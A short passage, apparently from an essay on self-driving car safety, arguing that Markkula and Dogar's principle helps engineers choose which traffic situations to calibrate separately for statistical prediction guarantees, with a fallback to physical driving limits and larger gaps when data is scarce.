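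Markkula and Dogar's principle is therefore a good way to decide where to focus effort, but it can't be used to show that the remaining errors are harmless. It could still make a statistical guarantee more useful by helping engineers choose which situations to calibrate separately, since they can't do so for every one. The best candidates are those in which a small prediction error changes the outcome. Where there are too few recordings to calibrate, the car can rely on the physical limits of what other drivers can do, but it then has to wait for a larger gap.
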